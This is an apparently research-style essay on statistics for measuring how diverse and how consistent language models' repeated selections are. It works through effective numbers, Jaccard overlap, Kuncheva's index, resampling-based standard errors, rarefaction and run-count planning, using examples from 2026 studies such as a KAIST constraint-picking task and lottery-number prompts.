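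Normalized entropy and the sum of squared shares can also give conflicting results when comparing text from people and language models. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (France and Albinsson, 2026), 173 students gave their impressions of five American cities, and six language models answered similar prompts in the role of a student. The students' answers had the highest or second-highest *normalized entropy*, which is entropy divided by the largest value possible for the number of different words used, but were only average on the sum of squared shares. France and Albinsson suggest that the students used a broad vocabulary fairly evenly but still shared some common associations, which count for more when shares are squared. A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that the students' answers were among the shortest. Normalized entropy measures only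 how even the shares are, not how many words there are, and it tends to be high in short texts, where few words repeat.

It is therefore better to report the Hill number at several orders than to search for the best order. Leinster and Cobbold recommend plotting it against the order, but they note that the values at 0, 1, 2 and infinity usually give a good idea of the curve. The value at infinity is easier to understand when reported as the largest share. If each run has several picks, the highest selection frequency is even easier to understand. Richness needs the most caution because it keeps growing as additional runs turn up rare options. Leinster and Cobbold also offer versions of the scores that count similar options as partly the same.

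*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) comes close to this kind of report. It examines 300 combinations from each of several methods, where each combination contains three "atoms", or building blocks for research ideas. For each method, it lists the number of atoms used, the order-1 effective number, the number of combinations that contained one of the ten most popular atoms, and the favourite atoms. Claude included sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying the inside of neural networks, in 42.67% of its combinations, and Gemini included them in 25.67%. Because each combination has three picks, Claude's figure corresponds to a selection share of 14.2%, and the largest possible share is a third.

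### The limits set by a fixed budget

A fixed budget restricts the values that diversity scores can take. Because no share can exceed 1/m, each squared share, p × p, is at most p × 1/m. The shares add up to 1, so the sum of squares is at most 1/m. It is lowest when all N options are equally common, which gives 1/N. It follows that

1 − 1/m ≤ GS ≤ 1 − 1/N and m ≤ EN ≤ N.

In the KAIST task, a model picks 20 of 200 constraints in each run, so GS must lie between 0.95 and 0.995 and EN between 20 and 200. A model that picked the same 20 constraints in every run would still have a GS of 0.95, which looks very diverse on a scale from 0 to 1.

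The other orders have the same limits of m and N. If a cell has very few runs, the upper limit is below N, because a model cannot choose more distinct options than it makes picks. The three runs of the small example contain nine picks, so EN could not have exceeded 9 even though the pool has ten options.

Another experiment by Jung and colleagues shows how much GS compresses differences within this narrow range. They gave GPT-5 four more instructions for the constraint task. Among these, "Conservative" describes a safety-oriented writer who stays within comfortable themes and provides clear endings, while "Transgressive" describes a risk-taking writer who takes on controversial subjects and avoids easy resolutions.

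| Instruction | GS | EN | Different constraints picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.9700 | 33.3 | 87 |
| Transgressive | 0.9761 | 41.9 | 111 |

EN is 26% higher with the Transgressive instruction, although GS differs by only 0.0061, which many readers would dismiss as negligible. GPT-5 would get an EN of 33.3 if it used about 33 constraints equally often, each in 60% of the runs, and an EN of 41.9 if it used about 42, each in 48%. Its actual choices were less even, since it picked 87 and 111 different constraints. In the 18 cells of the main experiment, GS ranges only from 0.976 to 0.992, while EN ranges from 41.8 to 130.0.

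Reporting EN itself, alongside its limits of 20 and 200, is clearer than rescaling GS so that its permitted range runs from 0 to 1. Rescaled GS is 0.44 for the Conservative cell and 0.58 for the Transgressive cell, so GPT-5 appears to be about halfway to maximum diversity. Rescaled EN is 0.07 and 0.12, so GPT-5 appears to have barely left the minimum. The results differ because GS rises quickly at first as EN increases and then flattens out, and it is already halfway through its range when EN reaches 36.

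Each run contains m different options, so part of a cell's diversity is present in every run. Dividing EN by the budget, m, measures the diversity between runs. This follows Jost's method, which separates the diversity within groups from the diversity between them by dividing the effective number of the pooled data by that of an average group. Here each run is a group with an effective number of m. EN/m ranges from 1, if all runs are identical, to N/m, which is 10 in the KAIST task. It is 1.67 in the Conservative cell and 2.10 in the Transgressive cell, so GPT-5's runs with the Transgressive instruction vary about as much as if it had alternated between two selections with no constraints in common.

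The minimum EN depends on the budget, so an EN of 20 means total repetition in the KAIST task but considerable variety in a task with one pick per run. Adding options that the model never picks raises the upper limit but doesn't change the score, whereas it does change Kuncheva's index.

### Lottery numbers

Żatuchin (2026) used EN on another task with a fixed budget in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*. He asked six language models for six different numbers from 1 to 49, about 200 times each, so EN had to lie between 6 and 49. The models scored between 9.9 and 18.0. In simulations of a fair lottery with the same number of tickets, 95% of the results were above about 46.6. Even a fair lottery scores lower when there are few tickets, and a simulated one with only 26 tickets typically scored 38.5.

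Żatuchin also counted complete tickets, which can reveal repetition that EN does not measure, because EN does not depend on which numbers appear together. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna had an EN of 12.4 and a version of Mistral Large had 13.2, so the two models spread their numbers about equally widely. But gpt-5.6-luna produced only eight different tickets in 200 answers, and half of its answers were the same ticket. Mistral Large produced 24 different tickets, and its most common ticket made up 27% of its answers.

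These figures combine four prompts whose wording strongly affected the results. When Żatuchin asked gpt-5.6-luna for "six different random numbers", it gave the same ticket in 96% of its answers and had an EN of 6.2, barely above the minimum. When he asked for "six unique random integers", the model's EN was 12.9. For xAI's grok-4.5, EN was 23.1 with the "different random numbers" wording but 7.4 when the prompt mentioned a lottery, so its combined score of 18.0 does not describe its behaviour with either prompt. Żatuchin also could not rule out that some providers returned stored answers, which would lower EN even if the model itself varied more.

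## Why the two scores nearly coincide when the number of picks is fixed

If every run has the same number of picks, the effective number determines the mean overlap between runs exactly, and in practice it almost determines the mean Jaccard similarity too. The diversity and consistency scores then measure nearly the same property of a model, even though diversity scores pool all the picks and consistency scores compare runs with one another.

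### From matching picks to matching runs

The relation is simplest when the model picks one option per run. If it picks an option with probability p, two independent runs both pick that option with probability p². Summing p² over all options gives the chance that the two runs agree, which is their expected agreement. This sum equals 1 − GS, where GS is the Gini–Simpson diversity, so each score can be calculated from the other.

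In an actual cell the two figures differ slightly, because GS allows the same run to be drawn twice and match itself. If a model answers "oak" six times and "maple" four times, the sum of squared shares is 0.52, but the agreement between different runs is 0.467. One time in ten, the second draw returns the same run as the first, which always matches. The other nine times, it returns a different run, which matches with probability 0.467, and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.467 = 0.52.

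The same reasoning works for m picks per run. Suppose each of a cell's R × m picks is written on its own slip of paper, and someone draws a slip, puts it back and draws again.

- With probability 1/R, both slips come from the same run. A run contains m different options, so the slips match with probability 1/m.
- With probability 1 − 1/R, the slips come from two different runs. There are m² ways to combine a slip from one run with a slip from the other, and the number of matching combinations is the number of options the runs share. On average, the slips match with probability (mean overlap)/m².

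Together, these give

sum of p² = [m/R + (1 − 1/R) × mean overlap] / m².

In the small example with the runs {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F}, the mean overlap is 4/3. The formula gives (1 + 2/3 × 4/3)/9, or 17/81, which is the figure that came from counting slips. Solving for the mean overlap gives

mean overlap = (R × m²/EN − m) / (R − 1).

With many runs, mean overlap times EN is approximately m². In the KAIST task, where m² is 400, EN is about 40 for a model whose runs share ten picks on average and about 80 for one whose runs share five. The derivation requires no assumptions about how the model chooses.

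Research on feature selection includes a different derivation of the same relation. Some of its stability measures compare pairs of selections, and others use how often the algorithm selects each feature. Nogueira and colleagues connect the two groups by proving that the mean overlap equals m minus the sum of the variances v of the individual options. In the small example, five options have a variance of 1/3 each, so the mean overlap is 3 − 5/3, or 4/3. The variances depend on the squared selection frequencies, which add up to m²/EN, so the theorem is equivalent to the slip-drawing formula.

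In *Demonstrating the Equivalence of List Based and Aggregate Metrics*, Ferrari Dacrema proved the same result for recommender systems, which choose a list of products or films for each user. Each user's list corresponds to a run. If all lists have the same length, the average overlap between users' lists and the Herfindahl index, which in that field's version is the same as GS, are both linear functions of the same sum of squared counts. Researchers in the field had treated them as different kinds of diversity measure. The proof also explains why an earlier algorithm made users' lists more diverse by dividing each item's score by its popularity. Recommending popular items less often lowers the sum of squared counts, which changes both measures.

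### The 18 KAIST cells

Jung and colleagues report the mean Jaccard similarity and EN of each cell but not the mean overlap, which the formula gives from EN. For GPT-5 with the Quality-focused instruction, EN is 41.76, so the mean overlap is (160 × 400/41.76 − 20)/159, or 9.51 picks. If every pair of runs shared exactly this many picks, the Jaccard similarity would be 9.51/(40 − 9.51), or 0.312. The reported value is 0.317.

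The table repeats the calculation for all 18 cells. Mean overlap and predicted J are calculated from EN alone, and the other figures come from Jung and colleagues.

| Model | Instruction | EN | Mean overlap | Predicted J | Reported J | Different options picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Quality | 41.8 | 9.51 | 0.312 | 0.317 | 113 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 42.8 | 9.28 | 0.302 | 0.307 | 123 |
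| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Creativity | 48.7 | 8.13 | 0.255 | 0.260 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | Creativity | 49.5 | 8.01 | 0.250 | 0.255 | 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | Creativity | 51.2 | 7.74 | 0.240 | 0.246 | 188 |
| o4-mini | Quality | 51.8 | 7.65 | 0.236 | 0.242 | 143 |
| o4-mini | Basic | 55.3 | 7.15 | 0.218 | 0.223 | 159 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Creativity | 56.6 | 6.99 | 0.212 | 0.217 | 184 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Quality | 56.7 | 6.97 | 0.211 | 0.216 | 185 |
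| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Basic | 60.2 | 6.56 | 0.196 | 0.201 | 174 |
| o4-mini | Creativity | 60.3 | 6.55 | 0.196 | 0.200 | 165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Quality | 62.0 | 6.37 | 0.189 | 0.194 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Basic | 64.2 | 6.14 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 196 |
| GPT-4.1 | Quality | 77.1 | 5.10 | 0.146 | 0.148 | 199 |
| GPT-4.1 | Basic | 83.9 | 4.67 | 0.132 | 0.134 | 200 |
| Qwen-Max | Quality | 120.2 | 3.22 | 0.088 | 0.090 | 200 |
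| Qwen-Max | Creativity | 123.9 | 3.12 | 0.085 | 0.087 | 200 |
| Qwen-Max | Basic | 130.0 | 2.97 | 0.080 | 0.082 | 200 |

Every prediction is within 0.006 of the reported value, although the reported values range from 0.082 to 0.317. Sorting the cells from highest to lowest Jaccard similarity also sorts them from lowest to highest EN.

The four additional instructions that Jung and colleagues gave GPT-5 provide a second test. If those cells also have 160 runs each, the predicted similarities are 0.426 for Conservative (0.432 reported), 0.332 for Optimistic (0.337 reported), 0.319 for Pessimistic (0.324 reported) and 0.310 for Transgressive (0.315 reported).

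Correcting for chance does not separate the scores either. In the KAIST task, Kuncheva's index is the mean overlap minus 2, divided by 18. It is about 0.42 for GPT-5 with the Quality-focused instruction and about 0.05 for Qwen-Max with the Basic one. With many runs, the index approaches

(1/EN − 1/N) / (1/m − 1/N),

which is one minus the rescaled version of GS that runs from 0 to 1. A researcher who reported Kuncheva's index as the consistency score and rescaled GS as the diversity score would be publishing nearly the same number twice.

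### One axis from repetition to near-random choice

Jung and colleagues define a model's disposition "through two dimensions", consistency and diversity, but the two scores measure the same dimension. Because GPT-5 has the highest consistency in the table, it must also have close to the lowest diversity. The models do differ along this dimension. GPT-5's Quality-focused runs share between nine and ten of their 20 picks on average, Qwen-Max's Basic runs share three, and chance alone would give two. Jung and colleagues conclude that the models form a "rigidity-exploration spectrum", in which each has its own selection logic "rather than a variation along a single, shared trait", but a spectrum is itself a single dimension.

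The same goes for the models in the middle, which Jung and colleagues describe as "balancing stability and exploration". No model could have avoided this balance, because a model with an EN of 130 cannot have runs that share nine picks.

The models may still have distinct selection logics, but the evidence for that has to come from which constraints they pick, and neither score records this. In the companion paper by Jung and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 never selected a constraint to write like a named author, while Qwen-Max selected such constraints far more often than the other models. The group's map of selection profiles also uses this kind of information.

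Low overlap can result from random choice as well as from exploration. Recommender researchers used to call the average difference between users' lists "personalization", but Ferrari Dacrema avoids that name because random recommendations can maximize the score. Qwen-Max's Kuncheva index of 0.05 is likewise close to what a random chooser would get, though a model that carefully evaluated the options and deliberately picked a different story each time could get the same value.

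A model's place on the axis also depends on the instruction, more than the summary by Jung and colleagues suggests. GPT-4.1's Jaccard similarity rises from 0.134 with the Basic instruction to 0.246 with the Creativity-focused one. Its runs share about three more picks, and it moves from fifth of the six models in consistency to third. Jung and colleagues call the effects of the instructions relatively small and single out GPT-5, whose similarity changes just over half as much. It is 0.062 lower with the Creativity-focused instruction than with the Quality-focused one.

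Surprisingly, the Creativity-focused instruction made the runs of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 more alike than the Basic instruction did. Only GPT-5 and o4-mini became less repetitive, and Qwen-Max hardly changed. Asking for originality can evidently lead a model to choose the same supposedly original ingredients each time.

### Why the predictions are slightly too low

All 18 predictions are a little below the reported values, for the same reason that the exact chance level of J is slightly above the simple estimate: the overlaps vary from pair to pair. The prediction would be exact if every pair shared the same number of picks, and the gap grows as the overlaps vary more. For moderate variation,

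mean J ≈ predicted J + 2m × (variance of the overlaps) / (2m − mean overlap)³.

The gap between the two scores gives a rough estimate of how much the number of shared picks varies. For GPT-5 with the Quality-focused instruction, that number has a mean of 9.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.9. GPT-4.1 with the Creativity-focused instruction has the largest gap in the table, and its standard deviation is about 2.2. For Qwen-Max with the Basic instruction, the standard deviation is about 1.5, slightly above the 1.3 of a random chooser.

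Jost's theory of effective numbers also explains the mismatch. In *Entropy and Diversity*, he derives similarity measures for two communities by comparing their average diversity with the diversity of the two combined. At order 0, which counts only the number of distinct items, the result is Jaccard similarity. At order 2, the order of EN, the result is an index that equals Dice overlap, the fraction of picks shared, when the two runs have equal length. Mean Dice overlap, rather than Jaccard similarity, is therefore the natural counterpart of EN.

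The gap could have been much larger. For a given mean overlap, mean J is lowest when all pairs overlap equally, which gives the predicted value. It is highest when every pair is either identical or has no picks in common, which gives the mean overlap divided by m. For GPT-5 with the Quality-focused instruction, these limits are 0.312 and 0.476, so mean J could have varied considerably without any change in the mean overlap. In all 18 cells, the reported value lies in the lowest 4% of the possible range.

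### Two lists or one large set

An invented example shows what a large gap would mean. One model has two fixed lists of 20 options with no overlap, and in each run it uses either list with equal probability. Another model picks 20 of the same 40 options at random in each run. Over many runs, each option appears in half the runs of either model, so any score that depends only on selection frequencies is the same for both.

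| | Alternates between two lists | Picks 20 of 40 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number | 40 | 40 |
| Mean overlap | 10 | 10 |
| Kuncheva's index, pool of 200 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Mean Jaccard similarity | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Standard deviation of the overlap | 10 | 1.6 |
| Runs that include two given options from the same list | 50% | 24% |
| Runs that include two given options from different lists | 0% | 24% |

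The first model has a higher mean Jaccard similarity because half its pairs of runs are identical and score 1, while the other half share nothing and score 0. Almost every pair from the second model scores near 0.33. The first model is more consistent in the sense that someone who has seen both of its lists can predict a whole run from the first pick. But two random runs from either model share ten options on average, so the first is no more consistent in average overlap.

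In the KAIST data, the overlaps have standard deviations of about two picks, compared with ten for the alternating model, so none of the six models simply switches between a few fixed lists.

Weaker patterns could still go undetected. Suppose the 40 options formed 20 couples and a third model always picked ten whole couples at random. Each option would always appear with its partner, but EN would still be 40 and the mean overlap would still be 10. Mean Jaccard similarity would rise only from 0.337 to 0.341.

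### Figures that add information

Richness is the easiest measure to add, and Jung and colleagues already report it. With the Creativity-focused instruction, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are close on both EN and Jaccard similarity, but GPT-4.1 used 188 of the 200 constraints and GPT-5 used 128. However, richness can be identical when EN differs. GPT-4.1 with the Basic instruction and Qwen-Max with each of the three instructions used all 200 constraints, but their ENs range from 84 to 130.

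The distribution of pairwise overlaps provides information that pick frequencies cannot. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly equal mean Jaccard similarities, but the similarity between runs varied more for Claude. A histogram of the number of picks shared by each pair of runs is even more useful, because a model with two fixed, non-overlapping lists would produce one peak at 0 and another at 20.

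To find out which options go together, researchers have to count how often each pair appears in the same run. The average over all pairs is useless when the number of picks is fixed, because it is the same whatever the model chooses. Every run of 20 picks contains 190 of the pool's 19,900 possible pairs, so the average pair appears together about 1.5 times in 160 runs. The useful information is in how much the counts differ between pairs, and pairs of common options are the most informative. If two options each appear in half of 160 runs and the choices are unrelated, they should appear together in about 40. A count near 80 would mean that the model treats them as a set, and a count near 0 that it treats them as alternatives.

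EN/m, the measure of diversity between runs, adds no information, but it expresses what both scores measure in a more intuitive unit, the effective number of distinct lists. In the table, it is 2.1 for GPT-5 with the Quality-focused instruction and 6.5 for Qwen-Max with the Basic one. With many runs, EN/m is one divided by the mean fraction of picks that two runs share. It is an equivalent number, so the model need not have that many separate lists. The alternating model and the one that picks 20 of 40 at random both have an EN/m of 2, but only the alternating model has two lists.

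### What changes when the number of picks is free

If the model decides how many options to pick, the equation linking EN to the mean overlap still holds, with the average number of picks in place of m. The theorem by Nogueira and colleagues, which they state for selections of any size, also still holds. But the average number of picks can now differ between models, so EN alone no longer determines how much the runs overlap.

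Suppose one model picks the same 40 options in every run, while another picks a random 20 of those 40 each time. Both have an EN of 40, but the mean Jaccard similarity is 1 for the first and about 0.34 for the second. Here, consistency and diversity are separate pieces of information, and a model can have high or low values of both.

Differences in run length within a cell weaken the relation further. If a model picks the same ten options in half its runs and adds the same 30 others in the rest, the average run has 25 picks and two runs share 17.5 picks on average. Treating all runs as equally long would give a Jaccard similarity of 17.5/(50 − 17.5), or 0.54. The true mean is 0.625, because runs of equal length are identical and score 1, while a short run and a long one score 0.25.

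EN/m also becomes harder to interpret. Pooling the picks gives long runs more weight than short ones, and Jost warns in *Entropy and Diversity* that when groups have unequal weights, GS cannot be meaningfully divided into diversity within groups and diversity between them. In one of his examples, the diversity within the groups is higher than the diversity of all the groups combined.

Jung and colleagues at KAIST have suitable data for comparing fixed and unlimited numbers of picks, because they ran their unlimited version 30 times per cell. Fixing the number at 20 had practical advantages, but it also left consistency and diversity little room to differ.

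## How many runs are needed and how uncertain the scores are

A cell of 160 runs contains 12,720 pairs, but only 160 independent observations. Each run takes part in 159 pairs, so a single unusual run lowers 159 overlap scores. Treating the pairs as 12,720 independent measurements usually makes the margin of error much too small.

Smaller experiments have the same problem. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) had DeepSeek answer 44 questions about a paper eight times, which gave 28 pairs of answers per question. It then used the similarity scores of these pairs to test whether consistency differed between questions. The test assumes the scores are independent, but the 28 scores for each question come from only eight runs, so they are weaker evidence than 28 independent scores would be. The conclusion that consistency differed is still probably right, because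 the average similarity was 0.921 for the publication reference and only 0.664 overall.

The size of the mistake depends on the model. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. If all runs are equally typical of the cell, the overlaps of different pairs are uncorrelated, and counting pairs as independent does little harm. If some runs follow the model's usual pattern and others depart from it, the true standard error can be up to √(R − 1) times as large as the naive one. That is 5.4 times for 30 runs and 12.6 times for 160. In this worst case, the standard error of the mean is

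(standard deviation of the pair scores) × √(2/R).

Chae and colleagues ran ten models 30 times each, which gives 435 pairs of runs per model. Llama 4 Maverick had a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.247 and Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.218. If the pairs were independent, this difference would be almost five standard errors. In the worst case it is less than one, so we can't tell from the published figures which of the two is more consistent. GPT-5.5 is more consistent than both, since its score of 0.405 is more than four standard errors above Llama's even in the worst case.

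### Deleting or resampling whole runs

The average over all pairs is still the right estimate. It is called a *U-statistic*, and its expected value is the same for any number of runs, as long as there are at least two. Only its uncertainty has to be calculated differently, using whole runs rather than individual pairs.

The *jackknife* does this by leaving out one run at a time. Researchers remove a run together with all its pairs, recalculate the mean, put the run back and go on to the next. The standard error is

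√[(R − 1)/R × sum of (leave-one-out mean − average of these means)²].

In the small example, the runs {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F} have pairwise Jaccard similarities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. Removing the first or second run leaves a mean of 0.2, and removing the third leaves 0.5. These three means average 0.3, and the jackknife standard error is √(2/3 × 0.06), or 0.2. Treating the three pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.1. Neither estimate is precise with so few runs, but the jackknife error is large enough to show that the score of 0.3 is very uncertain.

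*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) uses the jackknife this way for the similarity of stories. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) compares independent runs of groups of models, and its jackknife standard errors fell steadily as the number of runs rose from three to six.

The *bootstrap* simulates repeating the whole experiment. A program draws R runs from the cell at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and calculates the mean for this new set. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the means form a confidence interval. Because runs are put back, the program often draws the same run twice, and the two copies form a pair with a Jaccard similarity of 1. The program has to drop these self-comparisons, as *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) does in a study of customer feedback.

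Keeping the self-comparisons would raise the mean by about (1 − J)/R. For GPT-5.5 with 30 runs, the increase would be 0.02, close to the worst-case standard error of 0.024. In the small example, the mean would rise from 0.3 to 0.53. The bootstrap is of little use in that example anyway, because one resample in nine contains the same run three times and has no valid pair left.

Both methods assume that the runs are independent. That assumption would fail if the system returned stored answers instead of generating new ones, or if the model changed during data collection, and resampling the data afterward could not correct the problem.

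### A confidence interval and a test for comparing cells

For Kuncheva's index and the more general stability measure, Nogueira and colleagues provide a formula that needs no resampling. With a fixed budget, it becomes quite simple. For each run, add up the selection frequencies of the options it contains, and call the total t. A run made up of popular options has a high t and overlaps a lot with the others. The standard error of the index is then

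2/R × √[sum of (t − mean t)²] / (m − m²/N),

and the 95% confidence interval is the index plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

In the small example, t is 2 for the first two runs and 5/3 for the third. The formula gives a standard error of 0.09, and the interval around the index of 0.21 runs from 0.04 to 0.38. The formula is meant for large cells, and this interval looks far too precise for three runs. The jackknife gives a standard error of 0.32 for the same index. With a fixed budget, the two methods depend on the same sum and differ only by a factor that shrinks as runs are added. The jackknife standard error is 86% higher at five runs, 9% higher at 30 and less than 2% higher at 160.

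In *How to Measure the Stability of Feature Selection*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown checked their confidence intervals by simulating selections with known stabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. With 100 runs, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 93.8% to 94.3% of 10,000 repetitions. They also offer a web tool that calculates the interval from a table of ones and zeros, with one row per run and one column per option.

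To compare two cells, one divides the difference between their indices by its standard error:

T = (index 2 − index 1) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

If the true indices are equal, T lies outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

When both cells have the same budget and pool, this test can use the mean overlap instead of the index. Pairs of GPT-5's runs share an average of 9.51 picks under the Quality-focused instruction and 9.28 under the Basic one, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 in both cells. T would be close to 10 if the pairs were independent, and is about 0.8 in the worst case. Calculating its exact value requires the individual runs. The gap of more than six picks between the mean overlaps of GPT-5's Quality-focused runs and Qwen-Max's Basic runs is clear however dependent the pairs are.

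The KAIST experiment has 18 cells and therefore 153 possible pairs to compare. If no two cells truly differed, a 5% threshold would still produce seven or eight false positives on average, so anyone testing every pair needs a stricter threshold.

### Few runs make a model look less diverse

More runs reduce random error in the consistency scores. With few runs, diversity scores calculated from the observed shares are also systematically too low. For example, a single run of 20 picks always has an effective number (EN) of 20, even if the model would pick something different next time.

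The cause is the same kind of false match as in the bootstrap. EN is based on pairs of picks drawn with replacement, so it also compares each run with itself, which makes matches too frequent unless all the runs are identical. On average, the observed EN is therefore about

m² / [mean overlap + (m − mean overlap)/R].

The second term in the brackets is the error, which shrinks toward zero as R grows. If a model picks 20 of 200 options uniformly at random, the expected overlap is 2 and the true EN is 200, but the measured EN would be about 189 with 160 runs, 154 with 30 runs and only 71 with five runs.

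The correction is to leave out comparisons within a run, which gives

corrected EN = m² / mean overlap.

In the small example, this is 9/(4/3), so EN rises from 4.76 to 6.75. The corrected value can be higher than the six options the model picked because it estimates the value for a very large number of runs, which could include options that have not yet appeared. It can also exceed the size of the pool by chance, and it is infinite if no two runs share an option.

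The mean overlap for the KAIST cells can be calculated from the published EN. The table gives the corrected values and estimates of what the uncorrected score would have been with fewer runs.

| Chooser | Uncorrected EN, 5 runs | 30 runs | 160 runs | Corrected EN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Quality | 34 | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1, Basic | 52 | 77 | 84 | 86 |
| Qwen-Max, Basic | 63 | 113 | 130 | 135 |
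| Uniformly random | 71 | 154 | 189 | 200 |

At 160 runs, the correction hardly matters. At five runs, Qwen-Max would appear less than twice as diverse as GPT-5 without it, although the corrected values differ by a factor of 3.2. The error is largest for the most diverse models, so it distorts comparisons even between cells with equal numbers of runs.

Not every score behaves this way. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a correlation score for a small Gemma model that averaged 0.309 with ten runs and 0.322 with 100. According to the paper, the bias was roughly the same for all models and did not change their ranking. With EN, the bias usually doesn't change the ranking either, but it does change the ratios between scores, which are the main reason for using an effective number.

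A confidence interval for the mean overlap converts directly into one for the corrected EN. In the worst case, GPT-5's interval with the Quality-focused instruction runs from about 40 to 44, and Qwen-Max's interval with the Basic instruction runs from about 121 to 151. More diverse models have wider intervals because a small change in a low overlap changes its reciprocal a lot.

### Why richness keeps growing

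Richness never falls as runs are added. An option that the model selects 1% of the time has a 26% chance of appearing in 30 runs and an 80% chance of appearing in 160. A cell with 160 runs will therefore tend to have a higher richness than one with 30, even if the same model produced both.

Ecologists have long had this problem, because they find more species when they set more traps. Their usual solution is *rarefaction*, which reduces the larger sample to the size of the smaller one. For language models, this means taking every possible set of 30 runs from the 160 and averaging the richness of those sets. Nobody has to list the sets. If an option appears in n of the R runs, the chance that a random set of r runs includes it is

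1 − C(R − n, r) / C(R, r),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding up these chances over all options gives the rarefied richness.

In the small example, the three possible pairs of runs contain 4, 5 and 5 different options. The average richness is therefore 4.67 for two runs, compared with 3 for one run and 6 for all three. The curve has barely begun to flatten, so more runs would add options beyond these six.

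Rarefaction should be done by run rather than by pick, because the 20 picks in a run are not independent. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, extended rarefaction to all the Hill diversity scores. Their method for *incidence data*, in which each trap or plot records only which species are present, fits repeated selection well if each run is treated as a trap. They also extrapolated the curves beyond the observed sample and found the estimates accurate over short ranges. For richness, *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* recommends extrapolating to no more than two or three times the size of the smallest sample.

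The same work describes richness as highly dependent on sample size, the order-1 number as moderately dependent and the order-2 number as weakly dependent. That ranking suits communities with a few common species and many rare ones, but it fails for a chooser with no preferences. Thirty random runs from the KAIST pool would reveal about 192 of the 200 constraints, while the uncorrected EN would be only 154.

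Comparing models at the same number of runs can be unfair, because thirty runs might include nearly everything a repetitive model ever picks but only part of a varied model's range. Ecologists therefore also compare samples at equal *coverage*, which is the share of future picks that would go to options already seen. A simple estimate is one minus the fraction of picks that went to options seen in only one run. In the small example, four of the nine picks went to such options, so coverage is about 5/9, or 56%. Chao and colleagues give more refined formulas for incidence data, along with curves of richness at any chosen level of coverage.

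### Options the model never picked

With the Quality-focused instruction, GPT-5 left 87 of the 200 constraints unpicked in 160 runs. This does not mean that it would never pick them. If an option has a selection frequency of q, the chance of not seeing it in R runs is (1 − q)ᴿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest frequency that is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/R), or roughly 3/R.

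The limit is 1.9% for 160 runs, 9.5% for 30 runs, and 45% for five. A product that a shopping agent never bought in 160 trials could therefore still sell almost 19,000 times in a million purchases. To lower the limit to 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 runs without a sale.

The same calculation works for a group of options if the researchers defined the group in advance. For example, GPT-5 never selected any of the ten constraints that require writing like a named author. For a cell of 160 runs, this gives an upper bound of 1.9% on the chance that a run includes any of them.

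It does not work for the 87 unpicked constraints as a group, because the results themselves determined which constraints belong to it. A better estimate for the group uses the number of options picked in exactly one run. Dividing that number by R gives the average number of new options a run would add if it came last, and the next run should add about as many or slightly fewer. If a cell of 160 runs had 16 such options, about one further run in ten would contain something new. Unpicked options can therefore be fairly common as a group even if each one is very rare.

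Frequencies in the middle of the range are uncertain too. An option picked in 80 of 160 runs has a selection frequency of 0.5, with a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. With 30 runs, the margin would be 0.18.

### Choosing the number of runs

Extra runs keep reducing the error in an average score, with no natural stopping point, so the number worth doing depends on the size of the difference one wants to detect. Some researchers still look for a point at which extra runs stop helping. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) had a model rate one image 5,000 times and calculated how much the average varied for samples of different sizes. The variation fell roughly in proportion to 1/√R, where R is the number of runs. The paper settled on 50 runs because the curve looked nearly flat from there, but going from 50 runs to 200 would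 still halve the error.

Results can also appear to stabilize as runs are added because the samples being compared share runs. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which studies how often AI search engines mention brands, tests smaller numbers of runs by drawing subsets from the same ten. As the paper notes, subsets of nine are bound to agree closely, since any two of them share at least eight runs. Their averages vary only about a third as much as averages of nine fresh runs would.

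*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), which describes a protocol for measuring which brands language models recommend, gives the most detailed guidance. Żatuchin's company, Rankfor.AI, sells a product that uses the protocol, and all five studies he reanalysed came from his own research group. The first version recommended fixed numbers of runs for different purposes. He withdrew these recommendations in the second version because the reliability figures behind them came from synthetic data that his analysis program had substituted for the real results.

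The second version bases the number of runs on a pilot of about ten runs per cell. The pilot provides two variances. The *cell variance* measures how much the true averages of the cells differ, and the *residual variance* measures how much runs differ within a cell. With n runs per cell, the reliability of the cell averages is

G = cell variance / (cell variance + residual variance/n).

G is the fraction of the variation between observed averages that reflects real differences. To reach 0.80, the usual target, the residual variance divided by n must be a quarter of the cell variance, so

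n = 4 × residual variance / cell variance.

Żatuchin applied this to the number of brands named per answer, on a logarithmic scale. In one data set, three models answered 250 different questions five times each. The cell variance was 0.414 and the residual variance 0.080, so G was 0.96 at five runs, and one run was enough to reach 0.80. In another, Gemini answered five versions of a single question about Valentine's gifts, and G was only 0.27 at five runs, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.52. The rule gave an estimate of 56 runs to reach 0.80, but the data were compatible with a requirement as low as 19 runs, or with no number of runs being enough.

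The answers in the second data set were about as noisy as those in the first, with a residual variance of 0.082, but the averages for the five versions of the gift question were too close to tell apart through the noise. The number of runs that suits one comparison is therefore a poor guide to how many another needs, even for similar tasks.

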